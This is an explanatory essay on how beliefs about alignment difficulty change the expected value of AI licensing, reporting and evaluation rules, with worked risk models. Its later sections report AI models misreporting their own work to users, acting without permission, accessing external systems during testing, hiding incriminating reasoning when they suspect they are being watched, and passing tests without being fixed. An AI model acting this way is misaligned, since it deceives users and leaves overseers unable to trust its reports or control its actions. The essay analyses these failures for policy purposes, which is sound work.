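# How beliefs about alignment difficulty shape the expected effect of AI governance on catastrophe risk

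## What are the two views, and which terms do they use?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because many researchers think these models or their successors could cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic or far worse. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have responded with rules, some in force and some only proposed, that require developers to seek approval, report dangers or submit their models to tests. Experts disagree widely about how much such rules would lower the chance of disaster, and even those who consider that chance high disagree with one another.

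Take Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the technical side of the problem for two decades. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argues that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like today's techniques, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay that Soares reviewed, blames missing science: developers do not know how to give such a system the goals they want it to have, or how to check that it has them. A licensing law does not supply missing science. The essay never mentions licensing by name, but it concludes that domestic oversight in the US, even with a few close allies copying it, "will not suffice". (That is weaker than saying oversight would do nothing.)

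A colleague of his, a biosecurity specialist, might be just as frightened but think that careful engineers could probably keep advanced AI under control. She would worry about a company that cuts its testing short because a rival is about to launch, and about a terrorist group that gets a model's help with a pathogen. She would expect a licensing law to help a good deal, since an agency could deny the careless company a license and require safeguards against the terrorists.

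She is invented, but parts of her diagnosis are easy to find in Washington. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI. He wants the American and Chinese presidents to make an enforceable deal to "end the reckless competition", but he did not endorse a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people.

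### Alignment, misuse and racing

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. The word "reliably" matters because, as MIRI points out, a system can answer an ethics test the way its developers hoped without having the values the test was meant to detect.

Alignment difficulty is how much time, work and new insight it would take to align AI systems more capable than people. MIRI places the problem near the high end of the scale and can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told US senators that the problem had turned out to be surprisingly hard and that humanity was nowhere near solving it. Someone near the low end expects today's training methods, with steady improvement, to be enough. Timing also matters, because a problem that needs ten years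 of work is much more serious if dangerous systems arrive in two years than if they arrive in thirty.

Misuse is simpler. People set out to do harm, and AI helps them do it.

Racing is competition between companies or countries to reach a more capable system first. President Trump expressed the attitude behind it at the United Nations in September 2026, when he said, according to Roll Call, "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Racing does its damage mostly indirectly. A careful developer accepts an "alignment tax", which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. A developer who fears coming second has a reason to avoid it. When someone names racing as the cause of a future catastrophe, they usually mean that it would lead a developer to skip a precaution, and that skipping it would let a misaligned system loose.

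Sometimes the rivalry is itself the harm. A government might bomb a rival's data centers for fear of falling behind, or armed forces that had rushed AI into their command systems might blunder into a war. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, includes escalation between AI-equipped militaries among the dangers. A war like that needs neither a misaligned system nor a malicious user, so it has to stand apart from the three routes to catastrophe that matter most for this dispute:

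- The unsolved-alignment route: a misaligned system causes the catastrophe, and no method known at the time would have prevented it.
- The skipped-precautions route: a misaligned system causes the catastrophe, and known precautions would have prevented it, but competition led the developer to skip them.
- The misuse route: people who deliberately use AI to do harm cause the catastrophe.

Which route a misalignment disaster belongs to depends on whether it would still have happened if the developer had been as careful as anyone then knew how to be. In practice, this is hard to judge. Suppose a company has a monitoring tool that catches nine in ten dangerous actions but triples the running cost, and the company leaves it switched off. If a disaster follows, the tool would probably have prevented it, but not certainly, so two honest people could assign the same disaster to different routes.

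Common ways of sorting AI risk make this disagreement harder to see. FAS sensibly suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy whether they mainly fear accidents, adversarial misuse or losing control of autonomous systems. But "losing control" covers both misalignment routes, and Soares and the biosecurity specialist disagree about the difference between those two routes.

Soares's side also takes competition into account. MIRI observes that a cautious project may halt voluntarily, but that this does nothing to stop incautious ones from continuing. On MIRI's view, though, ending the race between companies would not by itself prevent catastrophe, because whichever company finished first, even without rushing, would still not know how to align what it had built.

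### What the rules require of a developer

*Ordinary rules* are licensing, reporting and evaluation mandates that let frontier development continue. A *time-buying measure* is a policy meant to delay more capable AI, from a slowdown of a few months to an international halt. Bills often contain both.

A licensing rule forbids a developer to build or release a covered model until an agency approves, so the model stays blocked if the agency does nothing. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, written in 2023 when licensing was a popular idea, such a regime first needs a dedicated agency, plus clear criteria for eligibility or standards for testing models before they reach the market. Setting these up would take months if not years. The paper also warns that licensing could burden poorly funded developers most and leave the market to a few rich ones.

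The clearest current example is only a proposal, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 to create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that penalties would include up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

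The same bill would pause advanced development until the new safety rules exist and would ban superintelligence permanently. Both provisions would gain time, and only the approval requirement is an ordinary rule. Support for the bill is therefore poor evidence about what people expect from licensing. One endorser, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told reporters that a ban on superintelligence would be a positive change. Someone could hold that opinion without expecting the approval requirement to help at all.

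A power to block models is weaker than a licensing requirement, because a model is released unless officials act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would create such a power, impose a duty of care on AI firms, and override state AI laws.

A reporting rule requires a developer to tell an authority, and sometimes the public, certain facts about its models, but the developer doesn't need permission to continue its work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours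 to report incidents. At the federal level, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June proposal to require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

An evaluation mandate requires a developer to test a model for particular dangers or to let outsiders test it. What happens after a bad result depends on the rest of the law. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act combines this mandate with a power to block models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the mandate by running its own evaluations, fining providers and restricting a model's access to the European market.

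The main American counterpart is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026. It would combine independent audits with incident reporting, risk-management frameworks and model cards (public descriptions of a model). The duties would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports required outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The word "licensing" also comes up in discussion of this bill, which is confusing because there the evaluators, not the developers, need a license.

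Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its models. A company being assessed could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

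Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that these evaluators could certify themselves, which invites them to compete on low prices and lax standards. Hashim also objects that, to stop a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, and the court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and containment failures. After the criticism, Anthropic promised changes, especially to the wording that would override state laws.

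The draft's threshold for blocking shows how the three routes appear in legal text. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The first two are mostly misuse, and the third is misalignment. For misalignment, the wording does not distinguish between a developer that skipped a known precaution and one that had none to take.

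"Catastrophe" has no agreed size in this field. Each law or study defines its own threshold, which could be fifty casualties or the death of everyone on Earth, so readers learn little from a probability of catastrophe unless they know the threshold.

None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

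### Probabilities, leverage and cruxes

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing supposing that another is true. Nearly every alarming number about AI is conditional, but people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat the number. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not mount an aggressive response soon. Soares's forecast is likewise conditional on someone building smarter-than-human AI with methods like the current ones.

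A policy's effect is a comparison between two conditional probabilities, the chance of catastrophe with the policy and the chance without it. The law's *leverage*, for someone who puts the chance at 20% without a certain law and 15% with it, is the drop of five percentage points, or a quarter of the starting risk. Someone who goes from 90% to 85% also expects a five-point drop, but that is only about an eighteenth of the starting risk. The two people therefore expect the same effect from the law in percentage points, but the first expects a larger effect as a share of the starting risk.

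Two more quantities connect leverage to the routes. A *route share* is the fraction of a person's total catastrophe probability that comes through one route, and *route efficacy* is the fraction of that route's risk that a policy would remove. Soares's writing implies that the unsolved-alignment route makes up nearly all of his total probability, while it would make up only a small part of the biosecurity specialist's.

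A *crux* is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. FAS similarly tells policymakers to ask what evidence would change an advocate's mind, and whether it will arrive in time to act. If alignment difficulty is the crux between Soares and the specialist, then a convincing, tested alignment method whose only drawback was expense should raise his opinion of licensing, because an agency could then compel companies to use it. Proof that no known method works should lower the specialist's opinion of licensing.

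Alignment difficulty might not be the crux. People can doubt a licensing law because they think the agency would be slow and short of expertise, as the Stanford researchers feared, or because developers in other countries would ignore it. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could have the same doubts. Telling these explanations apart requires elicitation, which means asking people for probabilities or ratings by a set procedure, preferably asking the same people about both the causes of the risk and the policies meant to reduce it. The claim to test is that the larger the share of catastrophe risk an expert assigns to the unsolved-alignment route, the less that expert expects ordinary rules to help.

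## How does a belief about alignment difficulty become an estimate of a policy's effect?

Suppose the biosecurity specialist and an alignment pessimist, also invented, read the same licensing bill. The pessimist holds a milder version of Soares's opinion. Simple arithmetic shows how far apart their estimates of the bill's effect should be. Some kinds of pessimism about alignment change the estimate greatly, while others barely change it. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, and none of them has been measured.

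### Adding up the routes

A policy's leverage, as a fraction of the starting risk, is each route's share of that risk multiplied by the policy's efficacy on that route, summed over all routes.

Suppose the bill would remove 5% of the risk from unsolved alignment, 30% of the risk from skipped precautions and 40% of the risk from misuse. The 5% allows for luck, such as a mandatory test that happens to expose a dangerous system. The pessimist and the specialist accept all three percentages and differ only in how they divide the risk among these sources.

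| Route | Efficacy of the bill | Pessimist's share | Cut in pessimist's total | Specialist's share | Cut in specialist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved alignment | 5% | 80% | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| Skipped precautions | 30% | 10% | 3% | 40% | 12% |
| Misuse | 40% | 10% | 4% | 40% | 16% |
| All routes | | 100% | 11% | 100% | 29% |

So the pessimist expects the bill to cut the risk by 11%, and the specialist expects 29%. More than half of the pessimist's 11% comes from the two routes the pessimist considers minor. A pessimist can therefore support licensing for reasons that have little to do with alignment.

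The difference depends on how much more effective the bill is against some kinds of risk than others. If it also removed 30% of the unsolved-alignment risk, the cuts would be 31% and 34%, and disagreement about what causes the risk would hardly matter. The proposed explanation therefore holds only if experts divide the risk differently and ordinary rules work much worse against unsolved alignment than against the rest.

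If both people put the starting risk at 20%, the cuts are 2.2 percentage points for the pessimist and 5.8 for the specialist. But people who blame unsolved alignment often start much higher, as MIRI's leadership does. If the pessimist starts at 60% and the specialist stays at 20%, the same 11% relative reduction gives the pessimist a cut of 6.6 points, which is larger than the specialist's. The pessimist's cut is the larger one whenever their starting risk is above about 53%.

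A legislator weighing the bill against its costs should probably look at how many percentage points of risk it removes, since the bill costs the same whatever the starting risk is. The fraction of the risk removed is better for testing the explanation, since a higher estimate of the starting risk doesn't by itself raise it. An expert who tells an interviewer that licensing would help "a little" could mean either measure.

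### Difficulty as an unknown amount of work

An expert could derive the 5% from a belief about difficulty. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a way to do this for hard problems in general in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014).

Cotton-Barratt models each problem's difficulty as a threshold, D. People solve the problem completely once they have put D resources into it, and get nothing before then. Nobody knows D in advance, and for some problems nobody knows even its order of magnitude. Examples include economical fusion power and, closer to alignment, writing down a concrete description of human values. Roughly, a problem belongs in this group if no tenfold range of difficulty gets more than 30% of the probability.

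For such problems Cotton-Barratt suggests a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of difficulty the same probability, between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z resources is then

log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

and each doubling of z between those limits adds the same amount to it.

To apply this to AI, we can measure the resources in years of safety work at the field's current size. Suppose a developer would do half a year of safety work before launching a system more capable than people, and a rule requiring tests and approval would extend that to a year.

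An agnostic might think alignment will take anywhere from 0.1 years (about five weeks) to 1,000 years, with a 25% chance for each of the four factors of ten in that range. This distribution therefore passes Cotton-Barratt's test. Half a year of work gives a 17.5% chance of success and a full year gives 25%, so the rule adds 7.5 percentage points.

An optimist who is sure that alignment needs less than half a year puts the chance of success at 100% with or without the rule. A pessimist who is sure that it needs more than ten years puts the chance at zero either way. Both therefore expect six more months to make no difference.

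If an international halt that leaves room for 30 years of work replaces the rule, the agnostic's chance of success rises to 62%, which is 44 points higher than with half a year of work. The pessimist's chance rises from zero to 24% if their belief is log-uniform from 10 to 1,000 years.

| Belief about the work alignment needs | Success with half a year | Success with 1 year | Success with 30 years |
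|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist: surely under half a year | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Middling: 0.3 to 3 years | 22% | 52% | 100% |
| Agnostic: 0.1 to 1,000 years | 17.5% | 25% | 62% |
| Pessimist: 10 to 1,000 years | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Modest rules matter most to people who think the difficulty is moderate or who have little idea what it is. For someone whose whole range lies between 0.3 and 3 years, the extra six months adds 30 points, four times as much as for the agnostic. A strong measure can matter a lot to someone who sees no use in a modest one, so it is consistent for a pessimist to be indifferent to licensing but campaign for a halt.

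These figures are chances of solving alignment in time, and the chance of catastrophe may fall by less. If only half of the failures ended in catastrophe, the agnostic's 7.5-point gain would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 3.75 points.

### Which kind of pessimism matters

The agnostic's estimate depends little on how bad they think the worst case is. If the upper limit rises from 1,000 years to 10,000, the extra six months still add 6 points, but if the lower limit rises from 0.1 years to ten, they add nothing. Someone who thinks alignment might take centuries can therefore still expect a good deal from a six-month rule, but not if they rule out its taking less than a decade. A survey question about the average or most likely difficulty wouldn't measure that lower limit.

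In a follow-up essay on the value of research, Cotton-Barratt argues that a guess about how much more work a problem might need enters the calculation only through a logarithm, so even a bad guess causes limited error. But extra work can still look not worth doing if we believe that the problem is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or that any solution is certainly far off, like sending people to other stars.

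A lower limit can also arise when a task combines a part of unknown difficulty with a long, predictable one, a case Cotton-Barratt considers. Suppose any alignment method needed three years of trials before anyone could rely on it. Six extra months would then be worth nothing, even to someone who expected researchers to find the method next week.

The possibility that alignment is impossible is easier to handle, because one can multiply the estimated gain by the probability that alignment is possible. This method comes from an answer to a reader who asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practice a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. An agnostic who gives a 20% chance that nobody can align such systems should multiply each gain by 0.8, which leaves 6 points for six months and about 36 points for 30 years.

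Past failure raises the lower limit too. When people have worked on the problem without success, Cotton-Barratt cuts off the part of the range below the amount of work already done and rescales the rest. An agnostic who saw ten years of work fail would end up with the pessimist's range, 10 to 1,000 years, and another half-year would then add only about one percentage point. The example measures work in years at the field's present size, so MIRI's two decades on the problem count for less than twenty years, because the field was tiny for most of that time.

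People can also disagree about what the failures mean. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyzes someone who has to find an approach without knowing how hard the problem is, so a failure may be a sign of a bad approach or a hard problem. MIRI can take its own record as a sign that alignment is hard, while a critic can blame MIRI's methods for that record.

Experts usually describe difficulty by comparison, so their beliefs are hard to put into a formula. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of opinions that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo program and the P versus NP problem to impossible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the Apollo level is still very possible and that researchers have little evidence to rule it out. Hubinger is somewhat skeptical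 that alignment is as hard as P versus NP but allows that it could come close. Of the agnostic and the pessimist, Hubinger is closer to the agnostic and MIRI to the pessimist.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 essay, builds a finer scale from Olah's idea and treats research as a way of covering that scale one level at a time. *How hard a problem is alignment* tries to turn Olah's labels into amounts of work. Without such a conversion, two people who both label alignment "Apollo" could disagree about whether six months would help.

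The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) has a different purpose but gives a pattern similar to the difficulty model's. It examines when to launch superintelligence if the only aim is to lengthen the lives of people now alive. During the wait, people keep dying of ordinary causes while safety research gradually lowers the risk of the launch. Very fast safety progress favors an early launch because a short wait is enough, and very slow progress usually does too because waiting reduces the risk so little. The longest worthwhile delays come with intermediate to slow progress. However, if the starting risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, the best choice is never to launch, which closely resembles MIRI's position.

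Bostrom counts deaths during the delay as a harm, while leverage does not include them. His model supports the idea that delay is most worthwhile at middling rates of progress, but under his model a delay that lowered the chance of catastrophe would often still not be worthwhile.

### Who pays the alignment tax

The calculations so far treat alignment as either solved or unsolved. The alignment tax is what developers would have to give up for a solution, and it explains why modest rules do the most good when alignment is moderately difficult. According to Wiktionary, the term first appears in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In the talk, Christiano describes a tension between having an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is competent.

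In LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, no tax means that an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. The maximum tax means that alignment removes all of the system's performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and no system.

A developer will usually accept a small alignment tax without any law, and the tax can even be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 was far more useful than its base model, which had not gone through alignment training. Where alignment makes a product sell better, a rule requiring it would change very little.

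A larger tax is a different matter. Take the monitoring tool that triples the running cost. Any one company could perhaps afford it, but a company that switched it on alone would lose customers to rivals that left it off. A law that made all of them use it would remove that disadvantage, which is why the example gave the bill an efficacy of 30% on skipped precautions. (Formal models of AI races, such as the one in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, represent this by having competitors divide their spending between safety and performance.)

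If no method can make a system aligned, a law has no method to require. An agency could still refuse to license any system without proof of alignment. If the pessimist were right about the difficulty, no developer could provide that proof, and an ordinary licensing law would halt frontier development even if it never mentioned a pause. The line between ordinary rules and time-buying measures is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest.

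According to LessWrong, Christiano distinguishes between getting companies and governments to be willing to pay the alignment tax and reducing the tax through research. Ordinary rules mostly take the first approach, by compelling developers to pay. A long delay gives researchers time to reduce a tax that developers couldn't pay to one they could. Developers might still prefer not to pay it, so a pessimist who wants a halt now may also have good reason to want a licensing law when the halt ends.

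People disagree about whether developers would solve an easy alignment problem without intervention. Hubinger argues that if alignment only required developers to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, it would belong at the trivial or steam-engine level, where he doesn't expect them to fail. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that governments and developers aren't up to even that challenge unless they start to take the risk of extinction more seriously. If so, developers might skip precautions however small the burden, and a law could do plenty of good even if alignment is easy. Alignment research can't establish how small the burden must be before every company accepts it, because that depends on how the companies behave.

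The tax may also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares the safety investment a technology needs at each level of capability with what people have invested in its capabilities. Some safety problems have a clean solution that needs little investment afterwards, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others are more like computer security, where each advance in the technology creates new ways to attack it.

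On this account, the peak of the required ratio of safety to capabilities work probably matters most. The world should fairly easily meet the requirement if safety never needs more than 0.1% of what goes into capabilities, but it would need very serious coordination if safety needs 1,000 times what goes into capabilities. A sudden peak is also harder to meet than a gradual one, because almost all additional work might have to go into safety for a while after a big jump in capability.

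Cotton-Barratt expects AI's peak to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A law that set its requirements for today's models could then be adequate for years but far too weak in the few months that mattered most. An expert who expects such a peak should rate the law partly by how fast the agency could raise those requirements.

### Where the sums go wrong

A country that stops a terrorist's pathogen one year can lose control of a misaligned system the next. The route-share formula doesn't account for this, because it adds up the routes as if a world that avoids one catastrophe were then safe. This flaw matters most for the most pessimistic people.

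Suppose the bill weakens each danger by the same percentages as before, but what remains of each danger still threatens everyone, including people the bill has already saved. If the dangers are steady over time and the bill cuts them by 11%, the new chance of survival is the old one raised to the power of 0.89. The pessimist who started at 60% risk goes from a 40% chance of survival to about 44.2%, a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 6.6 by simple addition. For the specialist, the 29% cut increases the chance of survival from 80% to 85.3%, a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 5.8 by addition.

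The specialist now expects the larger effect by both measures. This would hold whatever risk the pessimist started from, because with those route shares the bill never reduces risk by more than 4.3 points. Someone who starts at 90% expects a reduction of only 2.9 points, whereas addition gives 9.9. The reduction is small because, when nearly everything is likely to go wrong, preventing one disaster mostly leaves people exposed to another.

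Routes can also reinforce each other. A rule that made developers guard their models against theft would hinder terrorists, and it might also slow the race a little, because a company that didn't expect rivals to steal its work would have less reason to hurry. In that case, estimating each route separately would understate the rule's total effect.

The two invented readers should also have used different efficacies. In the difficulty model, the agnostic thinks half a year will be too little in 82.5% of cases. The rule rescues 7.5 percentage points of those, so its efficacy on unsolved alignment is about 9% for the agnostic, while for the pessimist it is zero. With the pessimist's 80/10/10 split, the route-share formula then shows the bill cutting total risk by 14% under the agnostic's belief about difficulty, but by only 7% under the pessimist's own.

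A belief about difficulty therefore affects the estimate through both the share of the risk that comes from unsolved alignment and how much of that share a rule can remove. Extra time becomes more valuable as the believed difficulty rises from very low to middling, then loses that value as the difficulty rises further. A researcher who expected experts to think less of ordinary rules the harder they believed alignment to be could find the opposite in a group of optimists and moderates.

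One weakness of the difficulty model is that it counts alignment as solved once a method exists, even if nobody uses it. If there were a 30% chance that developers would find a new method too expensive and ignore it, the agnostic's gain of 7.5 points would drop to about 5.3. The difference is risk that would move from the unsolved-alignment route to the skipped-precautions route, where a different kind of rule might reduce it.

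The sharp threshold is a simplification too. Half-finished alignment research may lower the risk somewhat. In his later essay, Cotton-Barratt replaces the single line between safe and unsafe with a set of contours, each for a different level of risk. The contours lie close together when engineers understand a problem well, so a little more spending makes a large difference. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, the contours lie far apart, and a little more spending reduces the risk only slightly, but it does so at almost every level of spending.

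Progress on alignment depends on how much work people do as well as how much time they have. Six months in which a company's safety staff fill in application forms add nothing to what anyone knows about alignment. By the formula, doubling the staff for the original six months would do as much good as doubling the time, unless some steps have to wait for others. Cotton-Barratt suggests that some safety work can't usefully start until AI reaches a certain level of capability. If that is right, a month of delay just before a dangerous system is ready could do more good than a year of delay now.

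Finally, developers may respond to a safer method by taking bigger risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, if a company will launch as soon as it thinks the danger is below 5%, a better alignment method would bring the launch forward, but the danger on launch day would still be 5%. A licensing agency with a stricter limit could prevent that launch if it could measure the danger.

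## What can licensing, reporting and evaluation rules do about a misaligned model?

An agency can't refuse a misaligned model unless somebody has found out that it is misaligned, and finding out isn't enough either. If a law requires developers to test their models, it prevents a catastrophe only when a test detects the fault, someone acts on the result, and the action works. The law's efficacy is roughly a product of three probabilities:

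P(a test detects the fault) × P(someone acts, given detection) × P(the action prevents the catastrophe, given that someone acts)

The action could be repairing the model, training it further, delaying it or cancelling it. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, the rule is unlikely to work if any one step is unlikely to succeed.

The invented licensing bill removed 30% of the risk from skipped precautions but only 5% of the risk from unsolved alignment. The chain gives one way to reach those figures. Suppose tests expose 60% of the models that would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and someone acts on 70% of those results, so someone intervenes in 42% of cases. If the developer had skipped a known precaution, making it take that precaution might work 70% of the time, which removes 29% of the risk. If no known method would have helped, an intervention works only by luck, say 12% of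 the time, which removes 5% of the risk.

| Version of the rule | Skipped precautions: risk removed | Unsolved alignment: risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 29% | 5% |
| Tests detect every fault | 49% | 8% |
| Someone acts on 95% of results | 40% | 7% |
| Both improvements | 67% | 11% |

So even if the tests were perfect and the agency were never afraid to enforce the rule, a pessimist could still expect it to remove only about a ninth of the risk that worries them most.

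### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety test results. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The company turned to the safety of future models, and published the safety document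 for the next version, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation.

The first two links clearly held, since OpenAI's tests found the faults and the company gave up a launch it had wanted. It is harder to tell whether the third link held. A later model can pass the tests because engineers removed the fault, because a different training run never produced it, or because it has become harder to detect.

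The case is also weak evidence for a mandate, because OpenAI made the decision voluntarily. A mandate would have changed nothing here, though it would have made a difference at a company that would otherwise have shipped the same model. Zeff calls the decision rare for a major developer, which might mean that other companies ship models they should have held back, or just that they seldom get results this bad.

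A rule about releases also does nothing about a model that causes trouble inside the company. A month earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. An agency that reviewed models only just before public release would have reviewed this one too late. Review under the Sanders–Casar bill would at least start earlier, because it covers plans before development.

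### What a passed test tells an agency

Some faults are easy to test for once somebody has seen them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released at the start of September, describes an evaluation the company built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards.

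A model that fails none of 100 test cases could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases, for 95% confidence). Larger tests lower this limit. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. If a simulation of that size found no failures, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 18,000. Even that rate would allow about 55 failures a day in a system that handled a million tasks a day. This is tolerable if a failure means a deleted file, but not if it means the model escapes.

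This arithmetic assumes that the test cases resemble real use, which isn't true for a model that can recognize a test. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately alter its written reasoning to hide incriminating information, and that it seems more likely to do so when it suspects someone is watching. Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't fix this. If a model behaves well on 100 cases because it recognizes them as tests, it will probably behave well on 54,000 for the same reason.

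So in the worked example, the 60% chance of detection shouldn't apply equally to every fault. Tests are best at finding clumsy misbehavior, which is also the kind engineers are most likely to know how to fix. A system that conceals its aims well would lower the first and third probabilities. Some pessimists go further and argue that no test could certify a superintelligent system. Even if they are wrong, an evaluation mandate can be less useful than it looks.

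### Who acts, and how often the alarm is false

An evaluation mandate alone may leave the developer to decide whether to act on the results, and the developer loses money if it acts. Licensing gives a regulator the power to refuse permission, which mostly raises the second probability in the chain.

Evaluation rules can't ensure that every dangerous model is stopped, partly because tests raise false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches nine in ten of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags one in ten of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, the agency will get about 14 alarms, and more than nine of them will be false. After the first few, legislators will hear from companies whose harmless products the agency has blocked. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues more generally that false positives undermine a standard's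 credibility and create pressure to relax it, while false negatives let harm build up unseen.

Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers are in much the same position. Nobody knows how capable a misaligned model must be to cause a catastrophe, so each company can assume that its next model will still be below the threshold. A licensing agency could set an official threshold, but it would be partly a guess.

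Recent practice is somewhat more encouraging than this theory. Within about six weeks in 2026, OpenAI acted on warning signs at least three times. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek reported in August. It had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing because the model's hacking ability might reach the company's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1.

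But these actions required little sacrifice compared with those in dispute. GPT-6 Astra still came out, with its strongest hacking abilities limited to a small group of trusted testers, and a successor to GPT-6.1 followed within weeks. We don't yet know whether a leading company would hold back a model for two years.

### Repair, and refusal without repair

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored zero, the best possible result, on a test of whether it goes beyond its target, but the next version, GPT-6.1, did worse at staying within its authorization. The two results may come from different tests. Still, they suggest that an improvement in one model may be lost when the next is trained, so an agency would have to repeat its tests on every version.

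In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test also improved the score, but it didn't improve the results of separate audits. This is a concern for evaluation mandates, because a developer that knows the mandatory test could train for it and pass without fixing much of the model's misbehavior.

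Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". His claim is compatible with the other finding, because some methods can generalize well even though most do not. But it means a regulator who orders a company to retrain a model can't assume the retraining will work outside the conditions in which it was tested.

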